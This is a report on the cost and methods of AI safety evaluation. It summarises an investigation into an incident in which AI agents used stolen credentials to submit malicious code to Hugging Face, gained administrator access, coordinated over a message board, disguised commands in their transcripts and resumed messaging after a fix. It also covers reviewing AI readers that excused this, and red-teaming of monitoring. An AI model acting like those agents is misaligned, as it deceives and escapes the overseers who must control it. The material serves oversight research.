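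*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They used about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for queries to a model. OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and METR took no other payment.

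The credits paid for AI agents to read more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions, at about $310 per transcript. The transcripts alone are as long as roughly 10,000 novels, according to Semafor. At six hours per novel, one person would need 60,000 hours, or about 30 working years, to read them, which would cost $6 million at $100 an hour. If the three investigators had spent ten hours a day reading, they would have got through 0.3% of the text.

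At 130,000 tokens per novel and an assumed $5 per million tokens, having a model read the material once would have cost about $6,500, far less than $400,000. Most of the money probably went on rereading the same material with new questions. The investigators had agents manage trees of other agents, which sorted messages, traced them to their senders and looked for signs of tampering. They also ran experiments.

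METR has reportedly estimated that a rigorous two-month investigation would cost more than $10 million. Sixty days of API credits at the daily rate of the six-day visit would cost about $4 million, so the estimate presumably includes more staff and heavier use of models. According to its *Updates* page, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. A $10 million investigation would use about a seventh of that.

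### How the transcripts were chosen, and what went unread

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. This search favoured agents that took part in the attack. After Wijk and colleagues pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simpler search for the address of the main message board. That produced 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set.

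The investigators then checked the coverage with a random sample of 100 messages from the board, trying to trace each one to the action that produced it. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. By the rule of three, if all 100 messages had led back to an agent in the dataset, the missing share would be at most about 3%. Many transcripts had gaps, so the investigators could see only a little over 90% of the activity. The check is useful and takes little work, but it doesn't cover messages sent by other routes, and the agents had used several.

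OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, but the investigators saw almost nothing from those that never used the message board. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the package store, and none from the days after 13 July, when agents got further into OpenAI's own systems. They also could not run new tests on the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had shut it down.

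The three people read only a small part of the material themselves. Their AI readers wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and often buried the most important findings. One AI reader left a lot of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues noticed some of these errors only after some time, and they expect that others remain.

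The AI readers also tended to take the side of the agents they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description. The AI reader's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first had, if anything, been too harsh. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this reading and also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. Two readers built on the same model can share a bias, so agreement between them is weak evidence.

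Some of the records were unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that an agent had disguised as other commands. An automated sweep found 96 such cases but missed others, including one by the agent that had started the message board. Wijk and colleagues saw only small experiments of this kind, but they point out that fully successful tampering might leave no trace in a transcript.

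### An investigation is not a verification

Investigators of an incident try to explain how a known failure happened, but verifying a safety measure means estimating how often failures happen with the measure in place. The Hugging Face transcripts can't provide that estimate because OpenAI chose them from agents that had used the message board. More than half of those agents joined the attack, but the attackers were at most a few per cent of all the agents launched.

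The seven questions that OpenAI and the investigators agreed on also left out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether its repairs would help, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The price per transcript still gives a rough idea of what verification would cost. To rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000, a tester needs 3,000 clean runs chosen at random. Producing them would cost $5,500 at the earlier average price, and examining them as thoroughly as the Hugging Face transcripts were examined would cost about $920,000. A tester who only needs a yes or no for each run would pay much less but would be more likely to miss a disguised command.

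One measure taken during the incident was quick to apply and would have been worth testing. In early July, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the package store. It fixed that weakness and, on 6 July, switched to a fresh copy of the store, which wiped the old messages. It approved new experiments the next day. By the evening of 8 July, agents were exchanging messages again. They didn't need administrator access, because the ordinary permission to install packages was enough. A trial with a few hundred agents, followed by a search of the store, might have revealed this before the full launch.

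Finding weaknesses in a specific measure can be fairly cheap, though showing that few remain takes far more work. METR's list of updates includes two exercises from 2026 that looked for weaknesses. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents, and a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks on OpenAI's. Both exercises found several new weaknesses. At $100 an hour, the six person-weeks spent on OpenAI's system would cost about $24,000, which is very little compared with the cost of the computing power that OpenAI's monitoring uses.

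### Days instead of weeks

Outside testers often lack the time and access for either job. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. Many share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit.

Such limits weaken the conclusion a tester can draw. Suppose each agent run takes ten minutes and the connection allows 20 at once. A test of 30,000 runs then takes a little over ten days. A tester with only five days can finish 14,400 runs. Even if all are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 4,800, compared with one in 10,000 for 30,000 clean runs. The Hugging Face investigators had a similar problem until OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

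Harder tests can be expensive to build. EquiStamp, a testing company, told Axios that a client had asked for a hacking test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000 on the market where governments also buy them, so a test with 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million. Once a flaw is published and fixed, the test loses much of its value.

Companies also grant access voluntarily. Chan said that testers therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies, and that voluntary access also explains the short deadlines and limited connections. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, they kept in mind that a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, though they stand by their conclusions.

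### Embedded evaluators

In autumn 2026, some companies and testers began to try having outside evaluators work inside the company, with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model, and lists evaluation awareness as another weakness of pre-release tests.

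Subversion means attempts by a model to undermine its developer's control. Apollo Research says a developer should be able to show that (1) training did not reward subversion, (2) strong tests and red-teaming find no tendency towards it, (3) the model never attempted it while the company was using it internally, and (4) the company would notice if the model reasoned about it. Running a finished model through a set of tests mainly provides evidence for (2). The others require access to training environments, internal logs and monitoring systems, which explains much of the extra cost.

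Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. If all six stayed for a year at $100 an hour, their time would cost about $1.2 million, or three times the API bill for the Hugging Face investigation. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

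Spreading that cost over many models and measures makes it easier to justify. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had already assessed whole companies instead of single models, in a form METR could repeat regularly. Evaluators who stay also don't have to learn a company's systems from scratch each time. In the Hugging Face investigation, the second and third visits substantially changed the report, partly because the investigators had learned which data to ask for.

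The new arrangement goes much deeper than earlier reviews. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Deeper access for auditors can lead to less published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks after the new arrangement was announced. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

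According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A repeatable test would let a second group check the first group's result without seeing a company's secrets. It would stay useful only if it were kept out of the training data and were realistic enough that models didn't recognise it as a test.

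## What test suites for side effects cost to run

Training a model to avoid deception or to refuse to help with weapons could also make it worse at ordinary work, such as fixing software or booking flights. To check for such side effects, developers run a test suite, a fixed collection of benchmarks, before and after the training. This is fairly cheap for chatbots, but for agents it can cost far more than the training itself.

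### The bill for an agent leaderboard

The most detailed public accounts come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton-led project that compares AI agents on coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on HAL's 21,730 rollouts across nine models and nine benchmarks, which is the source of the $1.84 average used earlier. Because of the expense, they ran most of the tests only once. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that running everything eight times would cost about $320,000.

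*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that a single task on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 real software bugs, costs between $0.08 and $32. Part of the difference comes from model prices. At the time of the tests, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, compared with $0.10 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The cost also depends on the number of tokens, which depends heavily on the scaffold (the prompts, tools and control software around the model). Many scaffolds send the model the whole history of the task at every step, so the cost of reading it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, an agent reads 420,000 tokens over 20 steps and 1.64 million over 40. At Opus 4.1's price, one attempt at one task would cost $6.30 for 20 steps or $24.60 for 40, unless the provider discounts text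 it has already processed.

Spending more does not reliably produce a better result. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, one agent cost $2,828 and got 28.5% right. Another got 57.6% for $1,686, and the top agent on Princeton University's *HAL* website got 74.5% for $178. One reason is that a stuck agent keeps running up costs, for example by repeatedly clicking on a pop-up that won't close.

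Letting a model reason for longer also costs more, and Kapoor and colleagues found that it left accuracy the same or lowered it in 21 of 36 comparisons. Most of those comparisons rest on single runs, so they are better evidence that longer reasoning often brings no clear gain than that it lowers accuracy.

### Chatbot suites and tests that train models

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced HELM, a broad question-and-answer suite that cost between $85 and $10,926 per model in API fees. The $85 was for a coding model that received a tenth of the usual number of queries, and the cheapest general model cost $168 to test. Even the most expensive model cost less than two cents per query, about a hundredth of the average price of a HAL rollout. A newer suite, *MedHELM* (2025), runs 35 medical benchmarks at an estimated maximum cost of $805 to $1,806 per model, including fees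 for the models that grade open-ended answers.

Some benchmarks involve training models. On MLE-Bench, an agent enters 75 machine-learning competitions and has a GPU for 24 hours in each, so one pass uses 1,800 GPU-hours, plus any API fees. The table gives the price of evaluating one model, agent or design once. Most of the prices come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, and the medians come from Ndzomga.

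| Test | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | Up to about 850,000 queries | $85 to $10,926 |
| MedHELM (2025) | 35 medical benchmarks | $805 to $1,806 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 customer-service tasks | $0.31 to $180 (median $22) |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software bugs | $4 to $1,600 (median $163) |
| GAIA | 165 research questions | $7.80 to $2,829 (median $140) |
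| Online Mind2Web | 300 web tasks | $5 to $1,610 (median $276) |
| The Well | 80 training runs on physics data | about $2,400 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | 20 research papers to reproduce | about $9,500 |

Few safety measures need a test like The Well, which compares designs for physics models. But methods that make a model resist retraining might also stop customers from adapting it to harmless work, and a developer would have to train models to check for that side effect. *DunbaaBERT* (2026) gives an idea of the effort involved. It compared ten language models on four Urdu-language benchmarks, trying 20 combinations of settings with three random seeds each for each model on each benchmark. This took 2,400 training runs, or 240 per model, and about 254 hours.

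### Paying again for every version

Developers usually test more than one version of a model. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) point out that evaluation can cost more than pretraining, the main phase of training, when a developer tests every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training).

Testing every checkpoint of a model can take more compute than training it. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released Pythia, a family of 16 open models built for studying how training unfolds, with 154 checkpoints for each model. Training the version with 6.9 billion parameters took about 33,500 GPU-hours. Running the HELM benchmark on GPT-J, a model of similar size, took 860 GPU-hours. At that rate, testing would pass the training total at the 39th checkpoint, and testing all 154 would take about 132,000 GPU-hours, four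 times as much as the training.

This is a rough comparison, because GPU-hours depend on the hardware and software. HELM took only 540 GPU-hours for a model more than three times the size of GPT-J. Even at that rate, testing every checkpoint would take about two and a half times as many GPU-hours as training. Biderman and colleagues used a much smaller suite of eight benchmarks.

A developer who tries several settings of a safety measure has the same problem, since each setting produces another version to test:

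cost = price of one pass through the suite × runs per version × (1 + settings tried)

Measuring side effects requires testing the original model as well as each modified version. Ndzomga's median prices for seven of the HAL benchmarks add up to $790 per pass, so testing one modified version against the original would cost $1,580, and testing ten would cost about $8,700. Running all eleven models eight times each would cost about $70,000, or about $670,000 at the highest prices recorded for each benchmark. A staged search, like the one described for steering vectors, would avoid much of this cost.

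### A four-dollar change to a small model

Small open models are much cheaper to test, but they are also cheaper to change. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 3 million tokens, the size of Anthropic's set of advice on ethical dilemmas, takes about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ operations by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. On GPUs that each sustain 100 trillion operations per second, that is 1.6 GPU-hours, or $4 at the $2.50 per hour that *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* uses for an H100. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, which gives a cost of $2.40 to $4.80.

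To check whether the model still works as a coding agent, the developer then runs it on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified before and after the change. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, used an average of 426,000 tokens per rollout on these tasks. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports paying $0.39 for 1.84 million tokens from Qwen3-32B, or about $0.21 per million. At that price, each rollout would cost about nine cents, and the 1,000 rollouts about $90. The test costs more than 20 times as much as the fine-tuning, but it covers only coding and is too small to detect a modest side effect.

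### Why one run is not enough

Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 agent configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks to measure how much results vary between identical runs. The best and worst of each configuration's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

Runs still varied with the temperature set to 0, which should make a model always choose the most likely next token. Rounding errors and the way a server groups requests can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed slightly in wording. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task.

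Other researchers have found similar instability. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web-development tasks switched between pass and fail across two identical runs at temperature 0. In *AgentLens* (2026), half of the 32 test scenarios had mixed results over five repeats.

For a typical agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' data, scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between one run before a change and one run after it has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, because both runs add noise. A safety measure that had no effect on scores would therefore appear to lower them by two points or more in about one comparison in six, and a measure that really lowered them by two points would show no drop just as often.

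Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point change takes about nine runs of each version, and detecting a one-point change takes about 36. The table applies this calculation to the fine-tuned model.

| Step | Rollouts | Cost | Compared with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | none | $4 | 1 |
| One run before and one after | 1,000 | $90 | 23 |
| Nine runs of each, for a two-point change | 9,000 | $810 | 200 |
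| 36 runs of each, for a one-point change | 36,000 | $3,250 | 800 |

At HAL's average of $1.84 per rollout, the last row would cost about $66,000.

Repeating only the original model is cheaper. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran each unmodified agent three times to measure its noise, then ran most of the modified versions only once. This assumes that a change leaves the amount of noise the same, which the paper checked by repeating nine of the 24 modified versions. Even with unlimited runs of the original, the single run of the modified version would still have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the smallest drop the comparison could reliably detect would be about 4.2 points.

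The assumption could also hide a side effect, since a safety measure might make an agent less consistent without changing its average score. One agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' study solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but only 15.5% on all five attempts. A tester who ran each task once would miss a drop in the second figure alone, though people who rely on the agent every day would notice it.

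As with the tests for covert actions, repeating the tests doesn't make up for a narrow choice of tasks, and another 500 tasks might give a different result.

A small suite can still detect large changes. In *DeltaSelect*, Conn (2026) revised a coding agent's instructions and tested the agent 13 times on a small set of tasks, for $27.86 in total. The tests clearly showed that the final version cost 58% less to run, but not whether its six-point higher score was a real improvement. A suite of that size could also miss a six-point drop caused by a safety measure.

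### Sharing results

Some spending on tests duplicates results that somebody else already has. A company, a university and an auditor may all run the same model on the same benchmark, and each may publish only the final score. Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, provides a common format for results, a public store for them, and software that converts the output of popular testing tools. Princeton University shares complete records of the HAL runs, encrypted so that automated scrapers don't pick up the answers.

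*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined. This seems optimistic for agents, since using a result twice only halves its cost per use, and the same article estimates that shortening agent tests cuts their cost by a factor of two to 3.5.

The larger objection is that each newly modified model still needs its own runs, so shared records can replace only the runs on the unmodified model. A developer who tests one setting saves half the cost of the runs, but one who tests ten saves only an eleventh.

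Old results can also mislead if the testing conditions have changed. Kapoor and colleagues found that Together AI, a company that hosts models, had replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name, so results from before and after the change were not comparable. Conn cites tests in which changing only the software around a model moved its score by 2.8 points in one case and 5.1 in another. A developer who compares a modified model with someone else's old baseline could mistake such a shift for a side effect. Rerunning part of the baseline would help catch large shifts.

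Full logs are useful for more than calculating scores. A web agent that gives up and one that leaks a user's credit card number both score zero on a task, although only the leak is a safety problem. Kapoor and colleagues had a model search the logs and found agents using the wrong credit card to book flights. The logs also revealed that one scaffold contained examples from the test, which invalidated runs that had cost $1,000. Anyone who reads the shared logs can avoid paying for the same mistake.

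### Who can afford the tests

Almost anyone can afford simple tests. *The Paradox of Robustness* reports sending 16,564 short queries to eight models for $5.35. Independent groups struggle to test frontier agents, however. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* names academics, AI safety institutes and journalists, and estimates that comparing six models with three runs each could cost more than $150,000. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Anthropic's standard terms at the time also capped spending at $5,000 a month without special approval, even for its highest tier of customers.

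Cottier estimates in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that thorough and timely evaluation costs perhaps millions of dollars a year, and that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of nine to 900 each year. A group with little money could wait a year and run the same tests for much less, but by then people would have been using the model for a year.

These sums are small for the companies that build frontier models. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. The $670,000 programme described earlier, with ten settings, eight runs of each version and the highest recorded prices, would have cost about 0.01% of that. It would have cost about 0.5% of the $141 million that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent on such computing in a year.

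## Shortening a test suite with item response theory

A developer who can't afford to run a whole test suite on every version of a model can run a small part of it and use a statistical model to predict the results on the rest, a method called predictive sampling. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) cut MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, from roughly 14,000 questions to 100 and still estimated a model's score on the full test to within about two percentage points on average. At one cent per answer, this reduces the cost of a run from about $140 to $1.

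The method works because many questions in a test measure much the same thing. If hundreds of earlier models got one question right whenever they got another right, asking a new model both questions reveals little more than asking one. Item response theory (IRT), which testing experts use for exams such as the SAT, puts this idea into a formula.

### Abilities and difficulties

The usual version gives the probability that a model answers a question correctly:

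P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. When θ equals b, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a = 1, a model one unit above the question's difficulty answers correctly 73% of the time, and one three units above does so 95% of the time. With a = 2, those figures rise to 88% and 99.8%.

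To find these values, testers start with a grid of right and wrong answers from earlier models, with a row for each model and a column for each question. A program then searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the grid most probable. Maia Polo and colleagues took public results for 395 models, fitted the formula to three-quarters of them and checked its predictions on the rest.

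Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, use a simpler version in which every question has the same discrimination. They set the ability of the average earlier model to zero and calculate each difficulty directly from p, the average score of earlier models on that question:

b = ln((1 − p) / p)

A question has a difficulty of −1 if 73% of earlier models answered it correctly, and +1 if 27% did.

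For a new model, the tester keeps the question values fixed, asks a few questions and finds the ability that best explains the answers. The formula then gives a probability for every question the tester did not ask, so

estimated score = (correct answers + sum of P over the unasked questions) / number of questions

When a model answers only 100 of 14,000 questions, more than 99% of the terms in this estimate are predictions. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate that uses only actual answers. They choose 100 questions that each represent a cluster of similar ones, and weight each answer by the size of its cluster. They give the second estimate more weight the less accurately the IRT formula predicted the scores of earlier models.

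### Choosing questions one at a time

Any fixed set of 100 questions will be too easy for some models and too hard for others. Adaptive sampling chooses the next test from the results so far. In IRT, the usual rule is to ask the question with the most information about the model's ability:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

With a = 1, a question at the model's level gives 0.25 units of information, and one that is three units too hard or too easy gives about 0.045, because a near-certain success is as uninformative as a near-certain failure. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. Reaching a standard error of 0.2 takes 100 questions at the model's level, or about 550 that are three units too hard or too easy.

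These sums are somewhat optimistic. *Enough is enough*, a LessWrong post, explains that information can be added this way only if a model's answers to different questions are related through its ability alone. Real answers are also related in other ways, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted the formula to 102 models and used it to test six others at many points during their training. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, tends to pick a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. On MMLU, it predicted a model's rank on a related test better than a random sample with 50 times as many questions. Its scores also fluctuated less from one checkpoint to the next.

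Fluid Benchmarking's advantage over random sampling shrinks as the test gets longer. Averaged over the benchmarks, its predicted ranks were off by 10.1 places with ten questions, compared with 20.0 for a random sample of the same size. With 500 questions, the errors were 8.3 and 9.1 places.

Balkır and colleagues extend adaptive testing to tasks with graded scores, such as summaries and translations. Their method ranks several models at once and asks extra questions only of models that are next to each other in the ranking and whose order is still uncertain. It put about 87% of model pairs in the right order using 2% of the questions, compared with 81% for a random sample of the same number of questions.

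### What calibration costs

The 2% figure leaves out calibration, the work of estimating the question values from earlier models. Balkır and colleagues ran 17 models at four temperature settings on every question, which is equivalent to 68 full runs. The number of new evaluations needed to recover this is

break-even = calibration runs / (1 − share of questions used) = 68 / 0.98 ≈ 70

For a test in which models summarise government reports, calibration cost $248, a full run cost $3.76, and an adaptive run cost about seven cents. The price per question cancels out of the formula, so the break-even point is the same for a test with more expensive questions.

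A developer who compares one original model with ten modified versions needs only 11 runs and would lose money by calibrating on this scale. Calibrating on 17 models at a single temperature would lower the break-even point to about 17 runs, but the question values would probably be less reliable. For public tests such as MMLU, calibration can be free because leaderboards already publish the answers of hundreds of models. Many safety tests are private, to keep them out of training data, so their owners usually have to pay for calibration.

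### Large savings on chatbots, small savings on agents

Perlitz and colleagues found that HELM, the broad question-and-answer suite, could use 100 to 200 times less computation and still rank models in nearly the same order. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes the resulting procedure, Flash-HELM, which first tests every model with little computation, then uses more only on the top candidates. The staged search for steering vectors described earlier works the same way.

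Agent tests shrink much less. Ndzomga proposes keeping only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, because a task gives the most information when an agent's chance of solving it is near 50%. Across seven benchmarks, this reduced 1,006 tasks to 373. Individual benchmarks shrank by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3, close to the factor of 2 to 3.5 that *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives for agents.

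Agent benchmarks usually have only dozens or hundreds of tasks. The filter cuts SWE-bench Verified Mini from 50 tasks to 21, and a hundredfold cut would leave less than one task. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, only four of 65 tasks fall in the 30–70% range, too few for the filter to work.

| Method | Test | Reduction | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 representative questions (Maia Polo and colleagues) | MMLU | 140 times | Average score, to within about 2 points |
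| Flash-HELM | HELM | 100 to 200 times | Approximate ranking |
| Fluid Benchmarking (Hofmann and colleagues) | MMLU | 50 times | Ability to predict rank on a related test |
| Adaptive ranking (Balkır and colleagues) | Five text-generation datasets | 50 times | About 87% of pairwise orderings |
| 30–70% filter (Ndzomga) | Seven agent benchmarks | 2.7 times | Ranking, with a correlation of 0.93 to 0.95 |

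A small reduction in an expensive test can save more money than a large reduction in a cheap one. At median prices, Ndzomga's filter saves $447 of the $723 needed to run an agent through six of these benchmarks once, while shortening MMLU by a factor of 140 saves $139.

A first estimate of how hard each task is requires results from 5 to 10 earlier agents, and a stable one requires about 15. If a developer had to pay for 15 full runs on the six benchmarks, at about $10,800, the filter would take another 24 runs to recover the cost. The difficulty estimates also go out of date as agents improve, so Ndzomga recommends occasional full runs to check that the short test still gives the right ranking.

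### Failures that a short test can miss

Most of these methods aim to preserve the ranking of models, but a side effect of a safety measure is a change in one model's score, which can fall without changing the model's rank. Ndzomga found that the best short tests kept rankings largely intact when applied to new agents, but the share of the variation in scores that they could predict fell from 90% to as little as 54%. Ndzomga therefore advises against using the filter for claims about absolute ability.

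The ranking method of Balkır and colleagues has a similar limitation. When it ranked one model above another, it was right 99% of the time, but it left 51% of pairs tied, compared with 26% using all the questions. A modified model and its original will usually perform similarly, so a tie is the likely result, and a tie would not rule out damage from the safety measure.

An estimate of the average score can miss damage that is concentrated in a few subjects. The unlearning method CUT, described earlier, lowered one model's general-knowledge score by 1.5 points but more than halved its virology score. That 1.5-point drop is smaller than the 100-question test's typical error of two points. MMLU has 57 subjects, so a 100-question test has fewer than two questions per subject on average and might have none on virology.

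Adaptive tests also tend to skip questions that a model would almost certainly get right, although a new failure on one of those is a clear sign of a side effect. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, including 50 about safe medicine doses that are three units below the model's level. The original model gets about 48 of the 50 right. If a safety measure makes the model fail all of them, its true score falls by almost five points. An adaptive test that uses only questions near the model's level would omit all 50, and the formula would still predict a 95% chance of success on each. The test would reveal the damage only if the measure also made the model worse at the harder questions.

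Safety tests have many questions that barely distinguish between models, because most current models handle them well. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the method to six safety benchmarks. On one of them, a set of hostile conversations written by people, 67 of 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time. To build their fixed short tests, the researchers discarded questions on which the models hardly differed. With at most 82 models per benchmark, their cut-off removes only questions that every model handled safely or every model handled unsafely. Removing them makes sense for ranking those models, but if a safety measure caused a model to fail a discarded question that every model had handled safely, the short test would miss the failure.

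The largest saving was on AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts in 314 categories of risk. Six prompts, chosen separately for each model, ranked ten new models with a correlation of 0.91 to the full ranking. But six prompts can cover at most six categories, so at least 308 go untested for each model.

IRT contributed little to the savings on two of the six benchmarks. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, random samples did about as well as the adaptive method. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, about 556 random questions reached a correlation of 0.90, while the adaptive method had reached only 0.82 after more than 3,000.

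Selecting questions by discrimination helps to filter out those with wrong answer keys, which tend to have low discrimination. Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions in a 100-question adaptive test of MMLU, compared with 0.75 in a random one. However, stronger models may also fail a correctly labelled question more often than weaker ones do, because it tests for a problem that gets worse with ability, such as willingness to carry out a complicated harmful request. Balkır and colleagues remove all questions that stronger models fail more often from their adaptive tests, whether or not they are mislabelled.

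### Models unlike the earlier ones

IRT and related methods learn from earlier models, few if any of which had the safety measure that the developer wants to check. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested what happens when a new model differs from the earlier ones. It compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. Each method used a new model's answers to 50 questions to estimate its full score.

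In one experiment, the earlier and new models were drawn at random from the same group. In the other, the methods learned from the weakest half of the models and were tested on the strongest 30%, as when a developer evaluates a model that is better than its predecessors. The table gives the average error of several methods in percentage points.

| Method | New models similar to earlier ones | New models better than earlier ones |
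|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| IRT blend (Maia Polo and colleagues) | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Prediction corrected by a random sample | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Average of 100 random questions | 3.3 | 3.1 |

The regression learns from earlier models how answers to the 50 questions relate to the full score. Its predictions were very accurate for models similar to those earlier ones but very inaccurate for stronger ones. The IRT blend was much more accurate than the regression on stronger models, probably because it gives some weight to actual answers, but it was no more accurate there than a plain average. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports the same pattern on seven datasets. When the new models were stronger than the earlier ones, a plain random sample beat every method except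 the one that corrects its predictions.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method beats a random sample twice as large. Their averages support this for better models but not quite for similar ones, where the regression with 50 questions had a smaller error than a plain average over 100 questions. Still, when answers cost a cent each, asking another 50 questions is often simpler than building a prediction method.

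A safety measure rarely makes a model better at everything, so these figures don't apply to it directly. The more relevant finding is that almost every method's errors tended to grow as a new model's pattern of right and wrong answers differed more from those of earlier models. Maia Polo and colleagues likewise expect larger errors for models that fail simple questions but answer complicated ones correctly. Unlearning could easily produce such a model, which might fail elementary virology questions but answer advanced physics questions correctly.

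Some evidence suggests that IRT works on unusual models. Maia Polo and colleagues tried their method on 40 models that developers had fine-tuned for fields such as coding, biology and finance, and its accuracy fell only slightly. But those developers were trying to add skills, so the result may not hold for unlearning, which removes knowledge on purpose.

Adaptive selection also helps, because it chooses questions based on the new model's answers. Balkır and colleagues calibrated on models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, then ranked three models from other companies. On a test of truthfulness, a fixed set of the most discriminating questions ranked the three in roughly reverse order under both scoring methods, and nothing in the results indicated the error. The adaptive method did much better, though three models are too few to show how often either method would fail.

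### Safeguards and their cost

The most useful safeguard is to give the model a random sample of the whole suite as well. Zhang and colleagues use a method called augmented inverse propensity weighting to combine such a sample with predictions. With n random questions out of N,

estimate = average score on the sample + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for the other questions − average prediction for the sample)

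Suppose a suite has 10,000 questions and a modified model gets 70% of a random 200 right. The predicted scores were 75% on those questions and 76% on the rest. The corrected estimate is 70 + 0.98 × 1, or about 71%. The predictions alone would have given about 76%. The error cancels out if the predictions are too high by the same amount everywhere, but if they are useless, the estimate is little better than the plain sample average.

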